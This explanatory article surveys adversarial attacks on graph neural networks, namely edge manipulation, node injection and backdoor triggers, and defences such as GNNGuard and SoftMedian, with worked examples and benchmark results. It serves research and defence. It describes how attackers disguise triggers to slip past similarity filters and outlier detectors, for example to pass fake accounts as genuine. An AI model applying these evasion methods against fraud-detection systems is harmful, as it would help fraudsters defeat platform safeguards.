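# Defending graph neural networks against edge manipulation, node injection and backdoors with one defence

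## How graph neural networks work and three ways to attack them

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network that takes a graph as input. A graph is a set of items (nodes) and the links between them (edges). The GNN computes a representation of each node from the features of that node and its neighbours. In a social network, the nodes are accounts, the edges are friendships, and an account's features could be its age, its posting rate and the words in its profile. Engineers use GNNs to recommend products, predict the properties of molecules and forecast traffic. They also use them where somebody has a motive to cheat. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (Dai, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gives fraud detection in transaction networks as a typical task.

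The links often make a GNN more accurate than a model that treats each item separately, but an attacker can also exploit them. Someone who wants a fraudulent account to pass as genuine can change its links, link new accounts to it, or tamper with the model's training data. Researchers have mostly built defences against one of these attacks at a time. An exception is RGMoE, a model that *Backdoor or Manipulation?* (2025) tests against all three.

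### Message passing

Most experiments on the security of GNNs concern node classification, the task of predicting a label for each node. For example, a platform that looks for fake accounts knows the true labels of only a few accounts, perhaps those that moderators checked or other users reported. It trains a GNN on those few and uses it to label the rest. New users keep arriving, so the model often has to label nodes that were not in the training graph. Researchers call this the inductive setting.

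The core of a GNN is a step called message passing. Each node starts with its feature vector. In each layer, the node combines its neighbours' current vectors with its own to produce its new vector. After two layers, a node's vector also reflects the neighbours of its neighbours. In *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, Bahi (2026) traces both the strengths and the typical failures of GNNs to two properties of this step. The order of the neighbours makes no difference, and all nodes share the same trained weights, so one model can run on graphs of any size.

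The best-known version is the graph convolutional network (GCN). One of its layers computes

$$H^{(k)} = \sigma\left(\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,\tilde{A}\,\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,H^{(k-1)}\,W^{(k)}\right)$$

Each row of $H^{(k)}$ is the vector of one node after layer $k$, and $H^{(0)}$ is the table $X$ of original features. The adjacency matrix $A$ holds a 1 where an edge joins two nodes and a 0 elsewhere. The matrix $\tilde{A}$ is $A$ with 1s on the diagonal, so that each node counts as its own neighbour. The diagonal matrix $\tilde{D}$ holds each node's number of neighbours, itself included. It is used to scale the sum so that neighbour $u$ contributes to node $v$ with weight $1/\sqrt{d_u d_v}$, where $d_u$ and $d_v$ are the two neighbour counts, and the result is close to an average. Training sets the weights $W^{(k)}$, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers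 with zero. A final step turns each node's last vector into a probability for every class.

Averaging over neighbours helps when linked nodes tend to have similar features or labels, a tendency called homophily. If fake accounts mostly befriend other fake accounts, the neighbourhood average is a better guide to whether an account is fake than its own profile, because a careful spammer can make one profile look genuine more easily than twenty. However, the formula does not distinguish real friendships from false ones, since both appear in $A$ as a 1.

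### Three attacks on one small graph

For example, a fake account might have two neighbours, and all three accounts might have the value +1 on a single feature, such as a measure of spam-like posting. A very simple classifier averages the three values and labels the account fake if the mean is positive and genuine if it is negative. Here the mean is 1, so the classifier correctly labels the account fake.

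In an edge manipulation attack, the attacker adds or deletes links between existing nodes and changes nothing else. Suppose the spammer links the account to two ordinary accounts with the value −1. The mean falls to (3 − 2)/5 = 0.2, and the account still counts as fake. A third false edge brings the mean to 0, and a fourth brings it to about −0.14, which flips the label. Researchers often state the attack's budget, the number of edges the attacker can change, as a percentage of all edges in the graph. The attacker may want one particular node misclassified (a local attack) or as many as possible (a global attack).

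Edge manipulation requires some control over existing records, which in many settings nobody outside the platform has. *TDGIA* (Zou, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a citation network, where altering the references of a published paper is difficult in practice, but anyone can "publish" a fake one. Adding a fake paper is a form of node injection, in which the attacker adds new nodes and chooses their links and features, but leaves the existing nodes and links unchanged. In the small graph, a single new account with the value −4 flips the label by changing the mean to (3 − 4)/4 = −0.25. One account is enough because the attacker can choose such an extreme value, so a realistic budget limits the range of the features as well as the number of new nodes and the number of links per node. If the platform rejects any value outside −1 to +1, the attacker needs four new accounts instead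 of one.

In a backdoor attack, the attacker instead wants a model that gives a chosen label, the target class, whenever a certain pattern, the trigger, is present and that behaves normally otherwise. The trigger is usually a small group of extra nodes, although *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* (2026) also covers triggers hidden in the features of existing nodes. We can see why training matters by giving every account in the small graph a second feature, which is 0 for all ordinary accounts. The trigger is a new account with +1 on the first feature and 1 on the second. Attaching it to the fake account does not change that account's label at first, because the mean of the first feature stays at 1 and the classifier does not use the second.

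Now suppose the attacker can also change the training data, and so attaches such accounts to a number of training nodes and gets those nodes labelled "genuine". Training then ties the second feature to that label, for instance by giving its mean a weight of −8. The same fake account with the same trigger now scores 1 − 8 × 1/4 = −1 and passes as genuine. Accounts without the trigger have a 0 on the second feature, so their scores don't change, and an ordinary accuracy test shows nothing unusual. False labels are plausible in this setting. Dai, Lin and colleagues (2023) point out in *Unnoticeable Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* that many labels of malicious users come from user reports, which attackers can also file, and that attaching a trigger can mean linking a few fake accounts to a user.

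Attacks also differ in timing and in what the attacker knows. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026) defines an evasion attack as one that changes the graph on which a trained model makes its predictions, and a poisoning attack as one that changes the graph on which the model trains. Edge manipulation and node injection can be either. A backdoor needs access both during training, to plant the association, and afterwards, to present the trigger. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model and can compute gradients through it. In a black-box attack, the attacker does not have the model, and either trains a stand-in (a surrogate model) and hopes the attack also works on the real one, or sends queries to the real model and learns from its outputs.

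### The three attacks as one optimisation problem

It is possible to write all of this as one problem. Let $G$ be the clean graph, $\delta_{\text{train}}$ and $\delta_{\text{test}}$ the attacker's changes to the training and test graphs, $f_\theta$ the GNN with weights $\theta$, and $T$ the set of nodes under attack:

$$\max_{\delta_{\text{train}},\,\delta_{\text{test}}}\ \sum_{v \in T} s\big(f_{\theta^*}(G \oplus \delta_{\text{test}})_v\big) \quad \text{with} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} L(f_\theta,\ G \oplus \delta_{\text{train}})$$

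$\oplus$ means "with the changes applied", $L$ is the ordinary training loss, and $s$ is 1 if the attack succeeds on node $v$ and 0 if it fails. The changes must stay within the attack budget. The attacks differ in how they specify these terms.

| Attack | Change to the training graph | Change to the test graph | Success on a node | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge manipulation | None (evasion) or flipped edges (poisoning) | Flipped edges, same nodes and features | Any wrong label | Number of edges |
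| Node injection | None (evasion) or new nodes (poisoning) | New nodes with chosen links and features | Any wrong label | New nodes, links per node, feature range |
| Backdoor | Triggers on some nodes, whose labels become the target class | Trigger on the chosen test node | The target class, with nodes that carry no trigger unaffected | Poisoned nodes, size of the trigger |

Much of how researchers design attacks follows from the second half of the formula. In an evasion attack the weights are fixed, so the attacker has one search problem. In a poisoning or backdoor attack, every change to the training graph also changes $\theta^*$, so solving the problem exactly would require retraining the model at each step of the search. Backdoor designers therefore alternate between a few training steps on a surrogate model and one update to the trigger.

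The table also shows how similar a backdoor built from extra nodes is to node injection. At test time they look the same on the graph, since both attach new nodes to an existing one. But a backdoored model has already learned to respond to the trigger nodes, so their features can be quite ordinary, whereas an injected node's features must be extreme enough to shift the average across the existing node's neighbours.

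### Measures and datasets

Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked test nodes that a model classifies correctly. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of trigger-carrying test nodes that the model assigns to the target class. Attacks that aim to lower overall performance have no target class, so ASR has no obvious meaning for them. *Backdoor or Manipulation?* therefore reports accuracy on the attacked graph for edge manipulation and node injection, and ASR for backdoors. A good defence keeps accuracy on the attacked graph high and ASR low, without losing much clean accuracy. Dai and colleagues set a common protocol for backdoors, which holds out 20% of the nodes, attaches triggers to half of them to measure ASR, and leaves the other half untouched to measure clean accuracy.

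A trigger that has no effect can still have an attack success rate (ASR) above zero, because the model may assign some nodes to the target class anyway. This may be why weak triggers score around 30% on Pubmed, which has only three classes, but 0% on Flickr. A fall in ASR to 25% therefore means different things on different datasets.

Four datasets appear again and again:

| Dataset | Classes | Features per node | Nodes | Edges |
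|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 7 | 1,433 | 2,708 | 5,429 |
| Pubmed | 3 | 500 | 19,717 | 44,338 |
| Flickr | 7 | 500 | 89,250 | 899,756 |
| OGB-Arxiv | 40 | 128 | 169,343 | 1,166,243 |

Cora, Pubmed and OGB-Arxiv are citation networks, where each node is a paper labelled by subject. Flickr links images whose captions or other properties match. (Some papers list 1,443 features for Cora; the figure here follows Lan and Yuan (2026), in *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks on Graph*.) None of the four contains fraudsters or fake accounts, so the standard tests mostly leave out the case that motivates much of this research. In the tests by Dai and colleagues, GNNs trained on clean data classify about 83% of nodes correctly on Cora and 85% on Pubmed, but only 65.5% on OGB-Arxiv and 46% on Flickr.

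### PRBCD: false edges at scale

*Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) introduced Projected Randomized Block Coordinate Descent (PRBCD), the standard test for edge manipulation. Earlier gradient-based attacks stored a number for every possible edge, or about $n^2$ numbers for a graph with $n$ nodes. On Pubmed this already took around 20 GB of memory.

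PRBCD avoids this problem by considering only a random sample of possible edges at a time. Each edge in the sample gets a probability of being flipped (added if absent, deleted if present). The attacker computes how the loss changes with each probability, adjusts the probabilities in the direction that harms the model, and scales them back so that the expected number of flips stays within the budget. The attacker then replaces edges whose probability is zero with new random ones and keeps the rest. *Poisoning × Evasion* (2023), which builds poisoning attacks on the same principle, describes this as survival of the fittest. At the end, the attacker uses the probabilities to draw several sets of edges to flip and keeps the most damaging set.

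Geisler and colleagues also changed the attack's loss function. The usual choice, cross-entropy, rewards an attacker for making a wrong prediction even more wrong, so on a large graph much of the budget goes to nodes that the model already misclassifies. With another common loss, the attack can use its whole budget on confidently classified nodes without flipping any. They instead use the hyperbolic tangent of the margin between the highest-scoring wrong class and the true class. This function is steepest near the decision boundary and flat far from it, which directs the budget to nodes whose predictions can be flipped by changing a few edges. Losses of this kind could double the strength of an attack.

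On Cora ML, a dataset similar in size to Cora, changes amounting to 10% of the edges lowered a standard GCN's accuracy from 82.7% to 64.5%. On a product network with 2.4 million nodes, changes amounting to about 2% of the edges were enough to push accuracy below 60%. An MLP baseline, a plain neural network that ignores the links and so is unaffected by changes to them, reaches the same level, so the graph was no longer of any use to the model.

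Edges found for an evasion attack also work for poisoning. When Geisler and colleagues attacked single nodes of Cora ML with a budget of half the node's number of links, the success rate against a GCN was 65% at test time and 79% when they put the same edges into the graph before training. They caution that PRBCD finds a strong attack but not necessarily the strongest, so a model's accuracy under it is only an upper limit on its worst-case accuracy. PRBCD also needs gradients, so a defence that blocks them can look safer than it is.

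### TDGIA and newer injection attacks

PRBCD assumes an attacker who has access to the model and can rewire any part of the graph. TDGIA (Topological Defective Graph Injection Attack) requires neither. Zou and colleagues developed it after a public contest at the 2020 KDD conference, where hundreds of teams tried to mislead unknown GNNs by adding at most 500 nodes to a citation network of about 660,000. The attacks did modest damage, and the contest produced no general method.

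TDGIA first decides where to attach the new nodes and then what features to give them. It ranks existing nodes by a score with two terms, proportional to $1/\sqrt{\deg(v)}$ and $1/\deg(v)$, where $\deg(v)$ is the number of links of node $v$. These are the weights that common GNNs give to a neighbour. The score favours nodes with few links because they are easier to flip. In the small graph above, one newcomer of value −4 flips a node with two neighbours, but a node with twenty neighbours of value +1 would need a newcomer below −21. The score also depends on how confident a surrogate model is about the node. The attacker then adjusts the new nodes' features by gradient descent on the surrogate, using a loss that goes flat once a target is clearly misclassified. The attacker adds the nodes in batches until the budget runs out.

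Against the contest's twelve best defences, TDGIA lowered a weighted average accuracy (one that gives the most robust models the most weight) from 68.6% to 60.5%, while the best attack entered in the contest had lowered it to 64.9%. On OGB-Arxiv, adding 500 nodes with up to 100 links each lowered the same kind of average from 71.3% to 58.5% across seven GNNs. Simple filters can be evaded by an attacker who knows about them. Most of the contest's defences discarded any node with close to 100 links, so Zou and colleagues gave each injected node at most 88. They also proved that any GNN is in principle vulnerable to node injection if its predictions depend on the links but not on how the nodes are numbered.

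Injection attacks have since come to need fewer new nodes and edges. TIRBA, the 2026 attack by Lan and Yuan, adds one node and one edge per target and uses reinforcement learning based on the model's prediction scores. It steers the new node's features towards the average features of the class with the second-highest score for the target. Because the only edge must go to the target, the attack can vary only the new node's features. On Cora, a GCN misclassified 19.8% of targets without an attack, 28.6% under TDGIA with the same budget, and 63.8% under TIRBA.

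The corresponding figures for Pubmed are 23.7%, 70.0% and 88.8%, but a new node chosen at random produced 62.8%, so less of the result is due to the method. The comparison also somewhat disadvantages TDGIA, because its main idea is to pick the most vulnerable nodes for a shared budget, and it can't do that when each target gets exactly one edge.

*PEANUT* (2026) reduces the attacker's work further, as it needs no surrogate model, no reinforcement learning and no step-by-step optimisation for each graph. It still lowers the performance of several architectures under tight attack budgets. However, the attacker must be able to read the model's internal representations of the nodes, which a public service would not normally reveal.

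### GTA, UGBA and DPGBA: triggers that are harder to find

The earliest graph backdoors used one fixed trigger. *Backdoor Attacks to Graph Neural Networks* (2020) targets models that label whole graphs. The attacker picks a few random nodes in some of the training graphs, rewires them into a set pattern and changes the labels of those graphs. The same pattern activates the backdoor at test time. Later papers adapt this attack to models that label individual nodes, call it SBA and find it weak, especially on large graphs.

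*Graph Backdoor* (Xi, Pang and colleagues, 2020) proposed GTA (Graph Trojaning Attack), which adapts the trigger to the part of the graph under attack. A small neural network takes that part as input and generates a trigger with its own links and features. Training alternates between the GNN, which must behave normally on clean inputs, and the trigger generator, which must make the GNN predict the target class. In the original version, the attacker tampers with a pre-trained model and waits for others to download it; later studies use the generator to poison training data instead. On a network of Bitcoin transactions labelled legitimate or illicit, GTA reached an ASR of 89.7% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.9 percentage points. The best variant that used the same trigger everywhere reached 68.6%. On a network of Facebook pages, GTA reached only 69.1%, perhaps because the features there are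 all 0 or 1, which limits the triggers the generator can make.

Dai and colleagues then showed that such triggers are easy to remove. GTA does not require a trigger to resemble the node it is attached to, so the edges it adds violate homophily. On OGB-Arxiv, with 2,400 poisoned nodes, they removed the 10% of edges whose endpoints had the least similar features. GTA's attack success rate fell from 94.8% to 1.4%, while clean accuracy fell by about one percentage point.

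UGBA (Unnoticeable Graph Backdoor Attack) is designed to survive the removal of dissimilar edges. During training, it penalises any trigger edge that joins nodes whose similarity is below a set threshold. It also chooses which nodes to poison instead of picking them at random. The attacker groups the nodes of each class into clusters and poisons typical members, avoiding those with many links because a false label there would spread and noticeably lower accuracy. With 160 poisoned nodes on OGB-Arxiv, about one in a thousand, UGBA reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 96.6% with no defence and 93.1% after dissimilar edges were removed. In the same test, the defence cut GTA's ASR from 75.0% to 0.01%. Against a GCN with that defence, UGBA reached 94.1% and TDGIA 66.2%, though TDGIA had a harder task because it never alters the training data.

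UGBA also has a weakness, because its similarity measure, the cosine, compares the direction of two feature vectors and ignores their length. Zhang and Dai (2024) found in *Rethinking Graph Backdoor Attacks* that its generator can therefore produce triggers with abnormally large features, which a model memorises easily. They used a standard outlier detector, a network trained to reconstruct typical nodes, and discarded the 3% of nodes it reconstructed worst. On Pubmed, this reduced the ASR from 86.6% to 0 for GTA and from 92.3% to 0 for UGBA, and clean accuracy hardly changed.

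Zhang and Dai responded with DPGBA (Distribution Preserving Graph Backdoor Attack), which trains the trigger generator against a detector. The detector learns to tell triggers from typical clean nodes, and the generator learns to fool it. Triggers that look ordinary are harder for a GNN to memorise, so the training also pushes the representations of nodes with a trigger close to each other and to those of the target class. On Pubmed, DPGBA reached an ASR of 92.6% without a defence and 91.8% with the outlier detector. On Flickr, the figures were 96.4% and 94.8%.

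Hiding the trigger makes a backdoor attack less successful, at least on OGB-Arxiv, where DPGBA's ASR without a defence is 95.1% and UGBA's is 98.2%. This experiment also used larger budgets, with 565 poisoned nodes on OGB-Arxiv compared with the 160 that Dai and colleagues allowed. The larger budget raised GTA's ASR by more than 17 points, so ASRs from different papers are hard to compare unless the number of poisoned nodes is the same.

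## GNNGuard and SoftMedian: defences built for false edges, and how such defences were broken

A GCN weights neighbours by link counts alone, while GNNGuard (2020) and SoftMedian (2021) also use the neighbours' features. Both were designed to counter edge manipulation, though they also stop some injected nodes. Both did well in their first tests, but most of those tests used attacks that weren't designed to get around the defence. Other researchers later wrote attacks tailored to each defence, which removed much of the protection.

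### GNNGuard: less weight for dissimilar neighbours

*GNNGuard* (Zhang and Zitnik, 2020) builds on the finding that the most damaging attacks tend to add edges between nodes with different features and labels. At every layer of an existing GNN, the defence compares the two nodes joined by each edge and gives less weight to edges whose nodes differ.

It begins with the cosine similarity between node $u$ and each neighbour $v$, where $h_u$ and $h_v$ are their current vectors:

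$$s_{uv} = \frac{h_u \cdot h_v}{\|h_u\|\,\|h_v\|}$$

The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they have nothing in common and −1 if they point in opposite directions. GNNGuard then turns the similarities into weights:

$$\alpha_{uv} = \frac{s_{uv}}{\sum_{w} s_{uw}} \cdot \frac{N_u}{N_u + 1}, \qquad \alpha_{uu} = \frac{1}{N_u + 1}$$

The sum runs over the neighbours of $u$, and $N_u$ is the number of neighbours with a non-zero similarity. The node's own vector gets the weight $\alpha_{uu}$, and all the weights add up to 1.

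Next comes pruning. An edge has a different weight at each end, because each node scales its own neighbourhood. A small trained function turns the two weights into a score, and GNNGuard sets the edge's weight to zero if the score is below a threshold. Finally, it mixes the result $\hat\alpha$ with the weights from the previous layer:

$$\omega^{(k)}_{uv} = \beta\,\omega^{(k-1)}_{uv} + (1-\beta)\,\hat\alpha^{(k)}_{uv}$$

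Training sets $\beta$, a number between 0 and 1. Without this memory, the graph could change abruptly between layers, which makes training unstable. The GNN multiplies each neighbour's message by $\omega$ and otherwise works as before.

*Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) reports that GNNGuard's released code leaves out the trained pruning function and instead drops every edge with a similarity below 0.1 before scaling.

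We can try this on the fake account from the previous section, which has the value +1, two neighbours with the value +1 and an injected neighbour with the value −4. With only one feature, the cosine is either 1 or −1. The injected node scores −1, so it gets a weight of 0. The account and its two real neighbours get a weight of 1/3 each, and the mean returns to 1. False edges to accounts with the value −1 fail for the same reason.

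GNNGuard compares only nodes that share an edge, so its running time grows in proportion to the number of edges. Zhang and Zitnik tested it against poisoning attacks, including Nettack, which changes a few edges to get a chosen node misclassified. They aimed Nettack at 40 nodes that the model had classified correctly and let it change as many edges as each target had. On Cora, a GCN classified 25.0% of the targets correctly without a defence, 70.5% with GNNGuard, and 52.5% with the best of three older defences. On OGB-Arxiv, GNNGuard raised accuracy on the targets only from 23.5% to 42.5%.

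GNNGuard was also tested against Metattack, a poisoning attack that aims to lower overall accuracy. When Metattack changed 25% of the edges in Cora, accuracy was 53.1% without GNNGuard and 72.9% with it. At 5% of the edges, the figures were 77.1% and 77.6%, so in this test the defence helped mainly against large attacks.

The method depends on homophily. If linked nodes naturally differ, as when fraudsters mostly deal with honest customers, a similarity test can throw away real edges. On an artificial graph where the labels depend on a node's position in the local structure, Zhang and Zitnik instead compared counts of small patterns around each node, such as triangles and stars. This raised a GCN's accuracy under Nettack from 38.5% to 71.5%. However, whoever runs the model has to know which kind of similarity real edges show.

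### SoftMedian: a mean centred on the median

A single extreme value can move a mean by any amount, but it has little effect on a median. SoftMedian, which Geisler and colleagues proposed in the same paper as the PRBCD attack, uses the median to decide how much each neighbour should count. It first computes the dimension-wise median $\bar{x}$, which is the median of each feature taken separately. It then takes a weighted mean in which vectors far from $\bar{x}$ count for little:

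$$\text{SoftMedian}(X) = \sum_v s_v\,x_v, \qquad s_v = \frac{\exp\!\big(-c_v/(T\sqrt{d})\big)}{\sum_w \exp\!\big(-c_w/(T\sqrt{d})\big)}, \qquad c_v = \|\bar{x} - x_v\|$$

Here $x_v$ is the vector of neighbour $v$ (the node itself counts as one of its neighbours), $d$ is the number of features, and $T$ is a setting called the temperature. As $T$ approaches zero, the result becomes the vector closest to the median, and with a very high $T$ it becomes the ordinary mean.

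For example, suppose a fake account and its three neighbours have the values 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3, and an attacker links the account to a node with the value −5. The plain mean is −0.16, which flips the label to "genuine". The median is 1.0. With $T$ = 0.5, the weights are:

| Value | Distance from the median | Weight before scaling | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.67 | 22% |
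| 1.0 | 0 | 1.00 | 33% |
| 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 27% |
| 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.55 | 18% |
| −5 | 6 | 0.000006 | 0.0002% |

The weighted mean is 1.04, almost the same as the 1.05 that the four real values would give on their own.

This works only while real values are in the majority. If the attacker adds three nodes with the value −1 instead, SoftMedian gives 0.93, while the plain mean is 0.17. With five such nodes, the median itself becomes −1 and the real neighbours become the outliers. SoftMedian then gives −0.97, much further into the wrong class than the plain mean of −0.09.

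Geisler and colleagues proved that SoftMedian has a breakdown point of 0.5, the best possible, which means that an attacker must control about half of the values to move the result arbitrarily far. They caution that this does not prove robustness to attacks, since a smaller shift may be enough to change a label. Half of a neighbourhood can also be very few nodes. In the version of Cora ML that Mujkanovic and colleagues used, a node has about four neighbours on average. An attacker who can also delete real edges needs to add even fewer false ones.

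In practice, SoftMedian also multiplies these weights by edge weights from random walks. Each node then averages over the nodes that a random walk starting from it visits most often, rather than only its direct neighbours. The random-walk weights account for part of the benefit. In tests by Geisler and colleagues on Cora ML, PRBCD edges lowered a GCN's accuracy to 64.5%. With the same edges, PPRGo, a GNN that uses random-walk weights, had an accuracy of 70.0% without SoftMedian and 77.0% with it. SoftMedian lowered PPRGo's clean accuracy by half a percentage point.

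SoftMedian also works on very large graphs, because it compares each neighbour with the median rather than with every other neighbour. On a citation network of 111 million papers, it reduced the success rate of attacks on single nodes from around 90% to 30% when the attacker's budget for link changes was a quarter of the node's number of links.

Later methods have improved on SoftMedian. *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation* (2023) introduced RUNG, another replacement for the mean. With 10% of the edges in OGB-Arxiv changed, accuracy was 41.8% for a GCN, 50.1% for SoftMedian and 61.2% for RUNG. On the unchanged graph, RUNG's accuracy was 70.2%, about one point below SoftMedian's.

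### Why injected nodes and triggers can get through

Both defences partly carry over to node injection, because an injected node can influence a target only through an edge. GNNGuard compares the nodes at the two ends of that edge, and SoftMedian treats the injected node's features as one more possible outlier. Neither calculation depends on whether the neighbour is new or was already in the graph.

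Ordinary injection attacks are especially easy for a similarity test to catch. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022) explained why in *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability*, using a simplified GNN without nonlinear functions. Suppose an attacker could harm node $u$ by adding an edge to node $v$. The attacker can get the same effect by injecting a new node linked to both and choosing suitable features for it. Adjusting those features further can do more damage than the false edge would have done, so without a defence, injection is at least as harmful as adding edges.

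However, Chen and colleagues proved that each step of this adjustment lowers the new node's cosine similarity to the target or leaves it unchanged. The attack gets stronger by making the new node less like its neighbour, and GNNGuard is designed to detect this dissimilarity. In their experiments, injected nodes did little or no damage against GNNGuard, while edge manipulation still changed some predictions.

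The attacker can respond by optimising for similarity too. Chen and colleagues added a term to the attack's loss that rewards each injected node for resembling the weighted sum of its neighbours' features. In tests with 38 defence models on six datasets, attacks with this term broke the defences that rely on homophily. A test based only on similarity cannot reject a false neighbour that is similar enough.

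The disguise still limits the attacker, because a node that has to resemble its target can't shift the target's average as far. This limit matters less for a backdoor, whose trigger works even with ordinary features. In the previous section's example, ordinary fake accounts have the features (1, 0) and the trigger node has (1, 1). Their cosine similarity is 0.71, far above GNNGuard's cut-off of 0.1, so the trigger node keeps a weight of about 0.20, compared with 0.25 in a plain average. The backdoored model multiplies the second feature by −8, so the fake account scores 1 − 8 × 0.20, or about −0.6, and still passes as genuine.

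Because cosine similarity ignores a vector's length, even a trigger node with the features (1, 9) just passes, with a cosine of 0.11. It gets a much smaller weight, but its second feature is so large that the account's score falls to about −1.8.

SoftMedian would almost completely suppress the (1, 9) trigger, because it measures distance, not direction. With $T$ = 0.5, it would also reduce the (1, 1) trigger's weight to 0.075, which is too little to flip the label. But if the defence is already in place during training, the model may learn a stronger response to the trigger, and a weight of −14 on the second feature would be enough to flip the label. A trigger closer to the median, or one with several nodes attached to a target with few links, would get through more easily. The RGMoE experiments, described later, test both defences against real backdoor attacks.

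### Repairing the whole graph, or training on disturbed embeddings

Pro-GNN keeps the averaging unchanged and instead learns a cleaned-up graph while it trains the GNN. It treats every entry of the adjacency matrix as an adjustable number and penalises changes that move the matrix too far from the original. Further penalties favour graphs with few edges, simple overall structure and similar features at the two ends of each edge.

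Pro-GNN therefore needs memory that grows with the square of the number of nodes, as did the attacks before PRBCD. Geisler and colleagues calculate that a full matrix for OGB-Arxiv takes about 115 GB, while a list of the existing edges takes 23 MB. Pro-GNN also has to decompose the matrix repeatedly during training, which is slow even on small graphs.

Adversarial training is another option. The model trains on disturbed inputs and learns to give the right label anyway. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Adversarial Perturbation for Graph Neural Networks*, proposed a version called PerturbEmbedding, which disturbs the nodes' internal representations (embeddings) in every layer. They argue that this covers several kinds of disturbance at once. If we leave out the nonlinear function, a change $\Delta_A$ to the edges has this effect on a layer:

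$$(A + \Delta_A)\,X\,W = A X W + \Delta_A X W = H + \Delta_H$$

A change $\Delta_X$ to the features adds $A\,\Delta_X W$, and a change $\Delta_W$ to the model's weights adds $A X\,\Delta_W$. In each case the result is the original embedding $H$ plus some shift $\Delta_H$. A model that gives the same prediction under all small shifts would resist all three kinds of change. PerturbEmbedding trains with both random shifts and shifts chosen to raise the loss.

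The argument does not fully cover real attacks. Yang and colleagues derive the part about edge manipulation for deleted edges, but attackers mostly add edges. The shifts used in training are also limited in size, and a false edge to a very different node may cause a larger shift.

PerturbEmbedding does not address backdoors, and it might not be able to. Adversarial training teaches a model to keep predicting its training labels under perturbation, so if an attacker has falsified some of those labels, the model learns to keep predicting the false ones too. Mujkanovic and colleagues similarly think that adversarial training on a poisoned graph might even reinforce the attack.

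### Seven defences under adaptive attack

By 2022 there were dozens of defences against edge manipulation, and most papers reported large gains. Mujkanovic and colleagues surveyed 49 of them and found that researchers had tested almost all with non-adaptive attacks. Typically, the researchers found harmful edges for an undefended GCN and then added the same edges to the graph that the defended model used. Such a test shows only that a defence stops edges chosen for another model. Research on image classifiers had already run into the same problem. Mujkanovic and colleagues point to two well-known studies, one that got around ten methods for detecting attacks and one that broke seven out of nine defences.

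They divided the 49 defences into categories and picked seven, mostly by number of citations, to cover the main approaches. They chose them before running any experiments and reported all seven results, so they did not select the weakest defences. They left out adversarial training, partly because an adaptive poisoning attack on it would take an enormous amount of computation.

The attacker in their tests knows the model, its weights, the data and the defence. In their general procedure, the attacker first works out how the defence operates and tries simple attacks. The attacker then computes gradients through the defended model, replacing any part that blocks them or makes them unstable. Next, the attacker chooses a better loss function, such as the one Geisler and colleagues designed for PRBCD, and carefully tunes the attack. The attacker uses the replacements only to find harmful edges,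 and the final test always uses the complete, unmodified defence.

| Defence | How it works | How the attack adapted |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard-GCN | Removes edges between nodes that share too few features | Used only edges that pass the filter |
| SVD-GCN | Replaces the graph with a simplified (low-rank) version | Favoured edges that survive the simplification |
| Pro-GNN | Learns a cleaned-up graph | Left out the costliest penalty and attacked several trained copies at once |
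| GRAND | Trains on many randomly altered copies of the features | Fixed the randomness and started from edges found against Pro-GNN |
| GNNGuard | Lowers the weight of edges between dissimilar nodes | Allowed gradients through the filter and avoided divisions by tiny numbers |
| RGCN | Represents nodes as probability distributions and plays down uncertain features | Needed almost no changes |
| SoftMedian | Plays down neighbours far from the median | Computed distances to all nodes, so that every possible edge had a gradient |

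SVD-GCN shows how much more damage an attack can do when it is designed for a particular defence. Nettack mostly affects the fine detail of the adjacency matrix, so SVD-GCN's designers kept only the matrix's 50 or so strongest components, which removes the false edges Nettack adds. But Mujkanovic and colleagues found that these components depend mainly on a few nodes, and that false edges between nodes with many links survive. They scored each possible edge by how much of it would remain and attacked with the highest-scoring ones. On Cora ML, changing 2% of the edges reduced accuracy to below 24%, far lower than for a GCN with no defence. They took about three days to develop a first working attack on SVD-GCN, compared with half an hour for Jaccard-GCN.

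The experiments used Cora ML and Citeseer, another small citation network, with five random splits of each. Global attacks could change up to 15% of the edges. Local attacks could make up to twice as many changes as the target had links. Mujkanovic and colleagues ran several attacks at each budget and kept the most damaging result. They also tuned the defences and the undefended GCN to be as robust as possible.

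They summarised each defence in one number, the area under its curve of accuracy against attack budget. For global attacks, they counted only the area above an MLP baseline's accuracy, since below that level it would be better to use the MLP, which ignores the graph.

Adaptive attacks lowered this measure by 40% on average, which was enough to change the ranking. The 40% refers to the area, not to percentage points of accuracy. Under global attacks, almost half of the defences did worse than the undefended GCN, and most of the others were about equal to it. GRAND and SoftMedian kept an advantage in some settings, though a smaller one than their original papers reported. Geisler and colleagues had already attacked SoftMedian directly, which was unusual at the time, but the new attacks still lowered its estimated robustness.

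The edges that worked against GNNGuard joined nodes with very similar features, which fits the argument about disguised nodes. The attacks also deleted more edges than they did against most other defences. GNNGuard can lower the weight of a suspicious edge but cannot restore a deleted one. Local attacks on SoftMedian also tended to connect similar nodes, though less strongly. This pattern disappeared in global attacks, perhaps because many false edges can change what counts as an outlier.

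As with PRBCD, these results are only upper limits on robustness. The estimate for the plain GCN is probably closer to the truth than those for the defences, because researchers have spent years improving attacks on it. The defences may therefore be even weaker than measured. The study provides less evidence about large graphs, because most of the defences could not run on them. Mujkanovic and colleagues did test a cosine-similarity version of Jaccard-GCN on OGB-Arxiv. It resisted a non-adaptive attack to some extent, but did slightly worse than a plain GCN under an adaptive one.

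### Adaptive testing since then

These results cover older defences, all seven of which date from 2019 to 2021. The case for adaptive testing does not depend on those seven, but later researchers have used such testing inconsistently.

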